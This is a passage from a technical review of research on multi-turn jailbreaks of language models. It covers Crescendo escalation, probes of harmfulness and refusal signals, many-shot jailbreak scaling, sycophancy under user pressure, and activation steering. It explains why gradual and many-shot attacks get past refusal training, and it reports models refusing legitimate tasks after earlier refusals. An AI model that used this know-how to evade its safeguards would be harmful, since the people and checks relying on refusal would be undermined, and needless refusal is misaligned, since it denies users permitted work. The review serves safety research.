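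To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful conversations. They conducted these by hand because the automated judge's definition of success didn't always match theirs. For each conversation, they kept the final reply fixed and varied the history before it, starting with only the last exchange and adding earlier exchanges one at a time until they reached the beginning. Each time, they recorded the model's activations at every token of the final reply.

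They then used a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to label each token as harmful or benign. They trained one probe for each model on activations from the circuit breaker and retain sets, using 2,400 examples from each. The probes' test accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the hardened one.

The share of the reply's tokens that the probes classed as harmful tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the conversation, usually most sharply with the second exchange. One conversation didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because its subject was unlike the harmful examples in the training data. With the full history, the replies lay closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. When the same replies followed the plain target request instead, the harmful share rose substantially in every case.

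A harmless equivalent is a paragraph about what the last person on the bookshop customer's list did at midnight. It is plainly a spoiler right after the question "Who is the murderer?", but it looks like literary conversation after three questions about how country-house mysteries work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer an explanation in which a gradual attack never enters the refusal region. No single message contains explicitly harmful context, so the activations stay in a benign region and the model answers. By the last turn, the conversation history supplies everything the model needs to produce the forbidden content, but the model's activations still resemble those for harmless text.

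The falling harmful share shows how the activations on a finished reply depend on the amount of history before it. It doesn't show the model drifting away from refusal during the attack, because the experiment counts turns back from the end of the conversation, so one exchange means the last one. To observe drift, the researchers would have had to record activations after turn one, turn two and so on. They also measured a reply that already complied, so the measurement came after the model's choice between refusing and complying.

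### Accumulated text and turn-taking

Researchers ran two further tests to find which part of the history matters. In one, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the markers that distinguish the assistant's messages and gave the model the whole history as a single user message. The harmful share hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. The same words had nearly the same effect when presented as the user's text, which counts against the idea that a model complies because its earlier replies commit it to complying.

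Turn-taking still matters to the attacker because it gets the model to write the material that the final request builds on. An attacker who sent everything in one message would have to write that material first.

In the other test, the researchers hid the model's earlier replies while it processed the final one, leaving only the user's messages visible. In some conversations the harmful share rose, so the model's own text had helped the final reply look benign. In others the share changed much less, and the user's messages seem to have been enough to make the reply look benign. Hiding text also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, which may itself have shifted the activations.

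### What the probe detects

Five conversations with one attack, on one small model and its hardened variant, are not much to generalise from. The paper's two-dimensional plots of the activations capture only 6.7% of the variance for the original model, and even the harmful and benign training examples barely separate in them. The results above don't depend on these plots, though, because the probes used all 4,096 dimensions.

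The probes' high accuracy is weaker evidence that they detect harmfulness than it seems. Bullwinkel and colleagues appear to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test data and make the test easier. More importantly, they trained the probes only on single-turn examples. Long conversations differ from those in length, style and subject as well as in harmfulness, and the probes may respond to any of these differences. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much the probes track harmfulness rather than something else.

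Related work shows that this is a serious problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that look for malicious instructions hidden in the documents and tool outputs an AI agent reads. Position in the conversation and text length alone, with no access to the model, gave an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on the standard test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary probes also raised false alarms on 41–80% of conversations with no malicious instruction. Adding matched harmless cases to the training data reduced this to 4–27%.

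Activations also drift during harmless conversations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, added up the movement of an agent's activations along a direction that separates unsafe from safe behaviour. If $h_0$ is the activation before the conversation, $h_{t+1}$ the activation after the latest piece of context and $u$ the direction, the steps add up to the total displacement:

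$$A_t = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^{\mathsf T} u.$$

On one benchmark, where attackers had inserted harmful instructions into otherwise harmless tasks, this measure performed only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57–0.71 across six models. Small harmless movements accumulated and hid the attack. The researchers then adjusted $u$ so that harmless movement averaged zero along it, and removed the main directions in which harmless movement varied. These changes raised the AUROC to 0.90–0.98.

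Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that attackers had split into turns that were each permissible on their own. These tasks are closer to gradual escalation, and separation was nearly perfect with or without the adjustment. So activations can contain a clear trace of an attack spread over many turns. A single-turn probe may class a reply as benign because it was trained on the wrong examples, even though the activations contain the information. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on agents, likewise found that probes built for single messages did not transfer directly to multi-turn conversations.

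A control for the Crescendo experiment would be to place the same harmful reply after several turns of unrelated, harmless conversation. If the harmful share fell as much as it did with the real history, the presence of a conversation would explain the drop in the probe's output. If the share stayed high, the original drop would be due to the content of the attack.

### Harmfulness without refusal

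The model might still comply even if its activations register that a conversation is harmful, because harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token before the reply. When the models answered harmful instructions, the activations at the earlier position mostly resembled those for harmful instructions they refused, but the activations at the later position resembled those for harmless instructions they answered.

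To check that the two signals have different effects, the researchers took harmless instructions and asked the model whether each could cause harm. Steering the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction does not represent harmfulness.

Among single-message jailbreaks, optimised strings of characters and role-play templates lowered the refusal signal, in some cases while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal. The claim that an attack never enters the refusal region can therefore mean either that the harmfulness signal stays low, or that it is high but the model still doesn't refuse.

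In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez favour the second version for multi-turn attacks. They studied Crescendo and two other attacks on three models with 7–9 billion parameters. As the conversations went on, attacks became easier to separate from harmless dialogues using the activations at the end of the user's message. They conclude that the attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness.

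This result and the Crescendo result can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. If a probe scores every attack 0.3 and every harmless dialogue 0.1, its AUROC is a perfect 1, because every attack scores higher than every harmless dialogue. But with a threshold of 0.5, the same probe classifies every attack as benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted tokens above a threshold learned from single-turn examples, whereas Husieva and Alvarez measured how well attacks and harmless dialogues separate. One study also examined the reply, and the other the user's message.

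The studies' results conflict more directly on turn-taking. Separation generally got worse when Husieva and Alvarez put a whole conversation into one user message, but the same change made almost no difference to the Crescendo probes. The different positions and measures may explain this conflict too, but the conflict means that the evidence against an effect of turn-taking comes mainly from five conversations.

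The separation may also rise simply because late messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, which would make them easier for anyone reading the text to classify too. A classifier's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it to decide what to write. Husieva and Alvarez ran no steering experiments that could test this. Their "refusal-related" direction is the difference between successful and failed attacks, which they treat as a stand-in for refusal. Its weak alignment with harmfulness shows that recognising a harmful conversation isn't the same as predicting whether the attack will succeed.

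*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals before and during the reply. Before the reply began, a persona-based jailbreak suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal active, a rewording attack did the reverse, and a request disguised as code suppressed both. Both signals returned once the model was writing, strongly for the first two attacks and more weakly for the third, but too late to stop the reply.

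The Crescendo probes didn't class most of the final reply as harmful, which they should have done if gradual escalation worked the same way. This may mean that a long, innocent-looking history affects even the activations on the harmful text. But the measurements aren't equivalent, because Chua and colleagues' comparison uses the tokens where the signals peaked. A reply could look harmful in their analysis and mostly benign in a count of all its tokens.

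Work on model weights gives another reason to separate refusal from the ability to produce harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing selected weights could impair either one without impairing the other. It interprets this as evidence that safety training adds a refusal "gate" in front of abilities that remain intact. An attacker doesn't have to weaken such a gate if the messages never trigger a refusal.

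### Larger models and reasoning models

The experiments on gradual escalation described above used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Studies of larger models addressed related questions. Wang and colleagues tested agents with up to 32 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues extended their analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion, but for attacks other than gradual escalation. All these models have public weights. Outside researchers usually can't record the activations of commercial models, so it is uncertain whether the results carry over to the strongest current systems.

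Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, provide the clearest example of activations leaving refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to estimate a refusal score at each token from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with poor safety results, the score stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the sequence, then dropped sharply near the end. The safer models showed little or no drop. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a related weakness in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, which could detect harm and still be persuaded not to refuse.

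The drop happens within a single reply to an openly harmful request. It shows that a refusal signal can appear and then disappear, but gives no evidence that gradual escalation has this effect between turns. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* does report a drop along the refusal direction across turns, but its STAR framework (2026) deliberately starts conversations near the boundary between refusing and complying. An attack that opens with an ordinary harmless question doesn't start near that boundary.

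### Starting in the compliance basin

If most gradual attacks never enter the refusal region, the basin account needs to be revised so that they start in a basin of compliance, where ordinary conversation would also lie. The attacker's task would be to stay there.

This version removes the difficulty with small steps, and it doesn't need the separate detector that the original version did. Suppose the state in the toy model starts at $+1$ and each message pushes it towards refusal. With a push of 0.1 at every turn, the state moves only to about 0.88, where the restoring force holds it, so the gradual attack succeeds. A single push of 1.1, representing the direct request, moves the state past the boundary and on to refusal.

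The reversed version predicts that the model will refuse if the plain target request replaces the last message of a successful attack, because a push of 1.1 from 0.88 still leads to refusal. If the attack had instead moved the conversation from a refusal basin into a compliance basin, the model should comply. The experiments on Crescendo's internal effects don't include this replacement. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the rest of the conversation when they used the plain request, and Husieva and Alvarez put it after harmless filler.

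A refusal in that experiment would not establish that basins exist, because a simple threshold on how harmful the current message looks in context would produce the same result. Sending a mild message after the refusal would distinguish the two explanations. If the model were in a basin, it would keep refusing, whereas with a threshold it would immediately go back to answering.

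## How strongly a refusal persists into the next turn

If refusal is a basin, a model that has just refused should tend to refuse again. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They used two public collections of requests that a model might refuse, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, and simulated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and collection. They ran similar conversations to study hallucination (false answers to factual questions) and sycophancy (going along with the user instead of the facts).

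### Refusal as a two-state Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The state here is behaviour, and it has two values: the latest reply was a refusal ($R$) or it wasn't ($N$). Simhi and colleagues counted how often each kind of reply followed the other, which gives four probabilities:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} P(R \mid R) & P(N \mid R) \\ P(R \mid N) & P(N \mid N) \end{pmatrix}$$

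The trace of this matrix is $P(R \mid R) + P(N \mid N)$, the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. The trace is 1 if the previous reply has no effect on the next one, because the two rows are then identical, and 2 if the model never leaves the state it starts in.

Refusal had the highest traces, 1.57 on SORRY-Bench and 1.59 on Do-Not-Answer, averaged over the three models. The two sycophancy datasets gave 1.33 and 1.14, and the two hallucination datasets 1.13 and 1.12. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 for hallucination and sycophancy, similar to the open models. The researchers didn't measure how strongly refusal persists in these two models, because the companies filter requests before the model sees them.

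On SORRY-Bench, the turn after a refusal was also a refusal with probability 0.90, and the turn after a non-refusal was also a non-refusal with probability 0.67. At these rates, a run of refusals lasts $1/(1 - 0.90) = 10$ turns on average, a run of non-refusals lasts $1/(1 - 0.67) \approx 3$, and the model eventually refuses on $0.33/(0.33 + 0.10) \approx 77\%$ of turns. If the model refused at that same rate but each turn were independent of the last, the runs would average 4.3 and 1.3 turns, so persistence makes both about 2.3 times as long.

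The effect of the starting state fades quickly. If one conversation has just had a refusal and another a non-refusal, their chances of a refusal $n$ turns later differ by $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda$ is the trace minus 1, or 0.57. The difference halves about every 1.2 turns, falling from 57 percentage points after one turn to 32 after two and 6 after five.

A chain like this has persistence but no permanent attractors. A conversation can leave either state, and the chance of a refusal approaches 77% whichever state it starts in. If both states were permanent attractors, the probability of staying in each would be 1, and a conversation would never leave its starting state. If they were basins that a conversation could occasionally leave by chance, both probabilities would still have to be close to 1. Three non-refusals in a row fall far short of the reliable compliance that the basin account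 describes. The chain also doesn't support the Waluigi claim that transitions go only one way, since about a third of non-refusals were immediately followed by a refusal.

### Similar questions get similar replies

All these figures depend on the order of the questions. To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues arranged each collection by similarity. They started with a random question, added the most similar unused one, and so on until they had one long sequence. Each conversation was a stretch of 20 consecutive questions from it. Neighbouring questions were therefore alike, so a model may refuse both for the same reason, even if its first reply has no effect on the second.

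Suppose the bookshop assistant receives all the questions about the endings of novels first, then all the questions about opening hours. It refuses the first group and answers the second. The trace will be close to 2 even if the assistant reads each question in isolation.

In a slightly more realistic example, the subject of a conversation sets the probability that the model refuses each request, which is 0.95 in three-quarters of conversations and 0.21 in the rest. Within a conversation, each reply is independent of the one before. Pooling the conversations and counting transitions still gives the published probabilities of 0.90 that refusal follows refusal and 0.67 that non-refusal follows non-refusal.

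This example also shows that the half-life of 1.2 turns is unreliable. The two kinds of conversation never become more alike, yet the chain fitted to them implies that their difference soon disappears. A chain fitted to real conversations could hide long-lasting differences in the same way. Comparing replies five or ten turns apart would be a better check than calculating the decay from adjacent ones. Simhi and colleagues found that the second and third replies back add some predictive power, though much less than the latest one. But this can also happen when history has no influence, because two refusals are better evidence than one that the conversation is on a subject the model usually refuses.

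The paper lacks an obvious control, which is to ask every question in a fresh conversation, put the replies in the same order and recalculate the trace. Any excess in the original trace over this one would be due to history. The control would take little compute, because the models always chose the most probable token and one reply per question would be enough.

It does have a version with shuffled questions, where persistence nearly vanishes:

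| Measurement | SORRY-Bench | Do-Not-Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace, similar questions together | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| Trace, shuffled questions | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Trace, same question after different replies (one Llama model) | 1.17 | 1.05 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that a change of subject removes the influence of history. That may be right, but shuffling also separates similar questions, so the trace would fall even if history had no influence. Their other variations don't separate the two explanations either. Alternating between two subjects removed the link between the trace and the models' activations, and keeping the subject the same for just one turn restored it. Both results fit either explanation, since each depends on whether adjacent questions are alike. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes one 86-turn conversation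 in which the model repeatedly refused on certain subjects while answering normally on others, which at least shows that a run of refusals doesn't always spread to other subjects.

The test in the last row of the table is the most useful because it holds the question fixed. The researchers compared the model's replies to questions that appeared both after a refusal and after a non-refusal, so the remaining differences must come from the transcript. The traces stayed above 1 but fell far below those in the first row. The comparison between the rows is rough because this test used one model and only 200 source questions per dataset, and having so few questions makes neighbours less alike.

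Replies to repeated questions also suggest that the question alone determined most replies. When the same Llama model met a question more than once in the similarity-ordered conversations, it gave both a refusal and a non-refusal for only 9.7% of such questions on SORRY-Bench and 16.4% on Do-Not-Answer. These percentages may understate the effect of history, though, because the conversations are overlapping stretches of one sequence, so a repeated question follows much the same questions each time.

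Every conversation also opened with a demonstration in which the assistant said that it refused to answer, so the experiment can't show how a first refusal changes a conversation. The labels are also rough, because a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "do not" and "cannot", which also occur in ordinary advice. A manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% of labels were wrong on average across the three kinds of behaviour.

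*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect of conversation history more cleanly, by inserting 20 refusals. The rate at which Llama-3.1-8B refused legitimate tasks rose from 0 to 14.8%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's rose from 0 to only 0.8%. So earlier refusals can cause later ones in some models, though even Llama still accepted most tasks.

### The angle between refusing and answering

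Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence in the hidden activations. They recorded the activation at the first token of each reply, in a layer about 85% of the way through the network, and averaged it separately for refusals and non-refusals. The angle between the two averages ranged from 34 to 67 degrees across the three models and two collections. The angle was 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination.

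Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, a wider angle tended to go with a higher trace. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the combinations identically. The paper's explanation for this "geometric trap" is that a model has further to rotate when the two kinds of reply are far apart. Activations did tend to stop short when the model switched between refusing and answering, covering 74–81% of the full angle on Do-Not-Answer.

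The shuffled conversations are a problem for this interpretation. The angles hardly changed (Llama's went from 67 to 69 degrees on SORRY-Bench), but the trace fell nearly to 1, so a wide angle evidently isn't enough to keep a model in its current state. The angle may be wide mostly because refusals start with the same few words, while other replies start in many different ways. Borderline questions could also explain why activations stop short after a switch, since a model might refuse or answer them with little difference in its activations. The correlation also depends partly on the choice of behaviours, since refusal scores high on both measures and hallucination low on both.

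### Measuring a restoring force

A trace measures how often behaviour stays the same, not whether it tends to return after a disturbance. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that tendency, called a restoring force, in *Drift No More?* They studied models that drift away from their instructions, not models that stop refusing. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. At each of eight turns, the researchers calculated a divergence $D_t$ between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference. A divergence of 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical.

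The divergence fluctuated within limits instead of growing. The researchers then fitted a straight line to its change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, the divergence has an equilibrium at $-a/b$ and tends to fall when above it and rise when below it. All the fitted slopes were negative, which Dongre and colleagues take as evidence of a restoring force.

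But a process with no memory also has a negative slope. If $D_t$ were a fresh random number at every turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one because most values are lower, and the slope would be $-1$. Without reminders, the slopes for the three models were $-0.96$, $-1.05$ and $-1.43$. The first two are almost exactly $-1$, so they are equally compatible with a strong restoring force and with a divergence that depends only on what the user asks at each turn.

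The researchers also tried reminding the model of its original goal. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was $-2.44$, which can't describe a stable equilibrium. Taken literally, it means each deviation leads to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction. More likely, the estimate is noisy. Seven data points could produce the published rank correlations, so each fit seems to use only the seven changes between eight turns.

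Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for that model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7. They helped more consistently in a second task, where models played customers of a shop or an airline. They reduced average divergence by 6–12% for all three models tested, and a judge rated the models' replies as more faithful to the customer's goal.

Even with better data, this method couldn't have found two basins, because it fits a straight line, which crosses zero only once and so gives a single equilibrium. In the toy model, the change per turn crosses zero three times, at the two attractors and the boundary between them. To detect all three crossings in a conversation, a researcher would need measurements far from equilibrium, including some from beyond the supposed boundary.

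### Models pulling each other

Researchers can also study how hard a behaviour is to shift by having models talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In self-play, a model debated a copy of itself, and in mixed play it debated a different model. The researchers represented the meaning of each reply as a vector of 384 numbers, so the state in this study is a summary of the latest reply.

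As evidence that each model's self-play ends in a region of its own, the paper reports a separation score above 1 for every model. This threshold is weaker than it appears. The score divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of model $A$ and those of its nearest neighbour $B$ by $A$'s own spread. If $\mu$ is the centre of a model's endpoints and $W$ their average squared distance from it, the score is

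$$S_A = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A},$$

which can never be less than 1. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are lower than that. The better evidence is that repeated runs with different random seeds ended in similar places.

Mixed play moved the models towards each other by unequal amounts. Ko and Geiping measured the pull on each model on a scale where 0 means it ended where it would have in self-play, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, at 0.665, and Claude Haiku the lowest, at 0.266. Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself also became more common in its partners. Across 17 pairs, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play, though one pair ended slightly further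 apart. The models also moved a lot in other directions, so they weren't just meeting somewhere in between.

The partner in these debates never stops pushing, so a model that ends partway towards its partner's position resembles the toy model stalled under a steady push of 0.1. To test whether the model would return to its original position, a researcher could replace the partner with a copy of the model halfway through the debate. Ko and Geiping's main experiments don't include such a switch.

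### When the pressure eases or stops

Recovery is hard to observe while the user keeps pursuing the same goal. In one set of conversations, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) used a second copy of each model as a persistent user. A classifier rated more of this user's messages as safe later in the conversation, but the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on how harmful the latest message was, the assistant should have recovered.

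This suggests that the history matters, but the pressure may not have eased. Salmani and Lewis note that a message can look safe and still pursue a harmful aim through indirect wording or a reference to earlier turns. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the user's earlier messages from that of the assistant's earlier concessions.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested what happens after the pressure stops, but with factual answers rather than refusals. A user argued for one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with increasing insistence, then told the model to ignore those arguments and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman read the probability of each option directly from the model before the conversation, under pressure and after this reset. The experiment covered seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and used 500 questions each from the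 TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro benchmarks. The table gives the average probability of the wrong answer the user argued for, for two of the models.

| Model and benchmark | No pressure | Under pressure | After the reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

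Recovery ranged from almost complete to slight, and the same model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other. Long histories without pressure had no such effect, so length wasn't the cause. The presence of the wrong answer in the text wasn't enough either. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, pressure left the wrong answer 0.30 more probable than before, compared with 0.05–0.17 when the false claim appeared without a user pressing it.

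The averages combine questions with very different results. With Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the wrong answer was no more probable after the reset than before the pressure for about half the questions. For the other half, it was more probable by at least 0.5 on average. Two basins would produce this split if the model returned to its original basin on some questions and stayed across the boundary on others. The split could also arise because the model knows some answers better than others. Increasing the pressure on a single question in small steps could distinguish these explanations. If there is a boundary, the probability of the wrong answer after the reset should jump at some point. Otherwise, it should rise smoothly.

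Shnaidman also compared ways of undoing the damage. A method succeeded only if the model's average accuracy and answer probabilities returned almost exactly to their original values. Out of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the reset, a retraction by the user, and an instruction with system authority each succeeded in 2, and asking the model to check its own answer succeeded in 3. Replacing the history with a neutral summary succeeded in 11, and deleting it succeeded in all 14, as expected for a model that keeps nothing outside the transcript. Some of the failures were near misses. For example, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA went from 0.93 under pressure to 0.11 after the reset, which was 0.04 above its starting value, and the limit was 0.025.

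Shnaidman raised accuracy without deleting anything by adding trusted evidence taken from the benchmark's own answers. Accuracy was 92.9% with this evidence, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset. Because the evidence contained the answer, this result doesn't show whether the model would recover after a much weaker correction.

The most informative result for the basin account comes from removing the pressure gradually. Shnaidman took five combinations with especially poor recovery and deleted some of the user's arguments before the reset. With the full history, the probability of the wrong answer after the reset was 0.46 higher than before the pressure. This excess was 0.41 without the strongest argument, 0.28 without the medium and strong ones, and zero without any of them. If mild pressure had left the state inside its original basin, the mild arguments alone should have left little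 or no excess. Instead, each argument seems to contribute something, as it would if the model were adding up evidence from the transcript. However, these are averages over many questions, so a gradual decline could still consist of sudden changes on individual questions.

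## Many-shot jailbreaking as a threshold in accumulated evidence

Many-shot prompts are useful for testing whether a model adds up evidence from its transcript, because the examples are all of one kind and a researcher can vary their number while keeping the final request the same. If a model refuses a request after 4 examples and complies after 64, it may have crossed from one basin into another, but the same change could occur without basins if a running total of evidence passed a threshold.

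### The power law

Anil and colleagues chose particular harmful replies and measured how probable each one was after $n$ examples. They took the logarithm of this probability, reversed its sign and averaged the results. The average, called the negative log-likelihood, is 0 if the replies are certain and grows as they become less probable. On every kind of task they tried, it followed a power law:

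$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ how fast it falls, and $K$ the floor it approaches. When $K = 0$, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a log-log plot. The line's height at one example, which the paper calls the intercept, depends on $C$.

This method can detect changes in the probability of replies too rare to appear in samples. It doesn't measure a success rate, though, because a model can word a harmful reply in many ways and any exact wording stays improbable. The probability of an exact wording is close to the success rate only for one-word replies such as "yes". If $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$ for such a reply, its probability rises without a threshold, from about 2% after 4 examples to 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

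The longest prompts had 256 examples and nearly 70,000 tokens. Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies to requests for harmful material was still rising at that length. On yes-or-no questions about personality, about 128 examples were enough to get the unwanted answers from all five models tested, including GPT-4. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples.

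Safety training raised the curve but didn't flatten it. This was true of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and of training against the attack itself, in which the model learned to give harmless replies after up to ten harmful examples. When the supervised version of this training was tested with up to 30 examples, the exponent had hardly changed. $K$ didn't change significantly either, though a change there could have given lasting protection.

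With $K = 0$, it takes $(C/L)^{1/\alpha}$ examples to bring the negative log-likelihood down to $L$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, training that doubles $C$ quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs, but the attack still works with enough examples. Anthropic says in its public account that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) start from Bayes' theorem in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They treat the model as if it held several hypotheses, which they call tasks, about where the text in its prompt comes from, and they treat each example as evidence for some hypotheses over others. For a jailbreak, we can think of the hypotheses as two kinds of speaker, one who complies with harmful requests and one who refuses.

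Let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the prior probabilities of the compliant and the refusing speaker, before any examples. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the probabilities that each would give a reply like those in the prompt. If $w_n$ is the probability of the compliant speaker after $n$ examples, then

$$\log\frac{w_n}{1 - w_n} = \log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + \kappa n \log\frac{P^+}{P^-},$$

and the probability of another compliant reply is $w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n) P^-$. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how much of an example's evidence the model uses. Each example adds the same amount to the log odds.

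Suppose the bookshop assistant receives a prompt full of invented exchanges in which an assistant gives away the endings of novels. The prior probability that the speaker is indiscreet is one in a thousand. An indiscreet speaker gives away an ending 90% of the time, and a discreet one 1% of the time. With $\kappa = 1$, each example multiplies the odds by 90, so two make an indiscreet speaker more likely than a discreet one. Real models usually need more examples, which corresponds to a smaller $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is about 0.24, each example triples the odds. The probability that the speaker is indiscreet is then 3% after three examples, 69% after seven and 98% after ten.

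If training makes the prior a thousand times smaller, it takes thirteen examples instead of seven to tip the odds. So a very large improvement in how the model handles a direct request gives only modest protection against repeated examples.

The account also fits a result about the topics of the examples. When Anil and colleagues tried to elicit deceptive replies, examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Someone who complies with many kinds of harmful request will probably comply with the next kind too, whereas someone who complies with only one kind may have a reason specific to it. The researchers didn't fit a Bayesian model to this result, but we'd expect it if examples are evidence about the speaker.

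Arora and colleagues first tested their formula on small models they trained on artificial sequences from five random processes. The processes were equally common in the training data, so the priors recovered from the models' behaviour should have been roughly equal, and they were. The formula also extrapolated best. Fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the remaining 95% with an average normalised error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve.

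The results for real models were less clear. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning, personality questions and many-shot jailbreaks. Average errors for the four formulas ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

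They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the fitted prior on unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the probability of the unsafe hypothesis still rose close to its maximum. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training changes the intercept but not the exponent. The support is only partly independent, because the prior is inferred by fitting one formula to a curve that other formulas fit about as well.

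In the small models, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed the per-example probabilities as well as the prior. With enough of this training, all the formulas fitted worse.

### Adding activation steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) extend the Bayesian account to activation steering. This technique adds a vector to a model's hidden activations while it runs, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

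Bigelow and colleagues' steering vector $d$ is also a difference between average activations, those for text that shows a target behaviour $c$ minus those for text that shows its opposite $c'$. Steering replaces an activation $v$ with $v + m\,d$, where $m$ is the strength. A negative $m$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Their model tracks the log odds of $c$ over $c'$, which they call the language model's belief. This state is a summary of the transcript and any steering, inferred from behaviour. For a prompt $x$ without steering, Bayes' theorem gives

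$$\log o = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term is the prior, which doesn't depend on the examples, so they replace it with a constant $b$. The second is the evidence. If every example favoured $c$ by the same amount, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Earlier work had found slower growth, so they let the $n$-th example contribute $A n^{-\alpha}$. The total is then approximately

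$$\int_0^N A n^{-\alpha}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

For steering, they assume that a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds. Adding $m\,d$ to the activations then adds a fixed amount $a\,m$ to the log odds, whatever the prompt. Since this has the same effect as changing the constant term, they describe steering as a change to the prior. The complete model is

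$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The four fitted constants have separate jobs:

- $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering.
- $b$ is the log odds with no steering and no examples.
- $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how quickly further examples lose value.

The probability of the target behaviour is $1/(1 + e^{-\log o})$. (An intermediate formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make examples reduce the behaviour they demonstrate.) The behaviour becomes more likely than its opposite when the log odds pass zero. Setting them to zero and solving for $N$ gives the crossover:

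$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This applies when $a\,m + b$ is negative. Otherwise the model favours the behaviour before it sees any examples.

### A worked example

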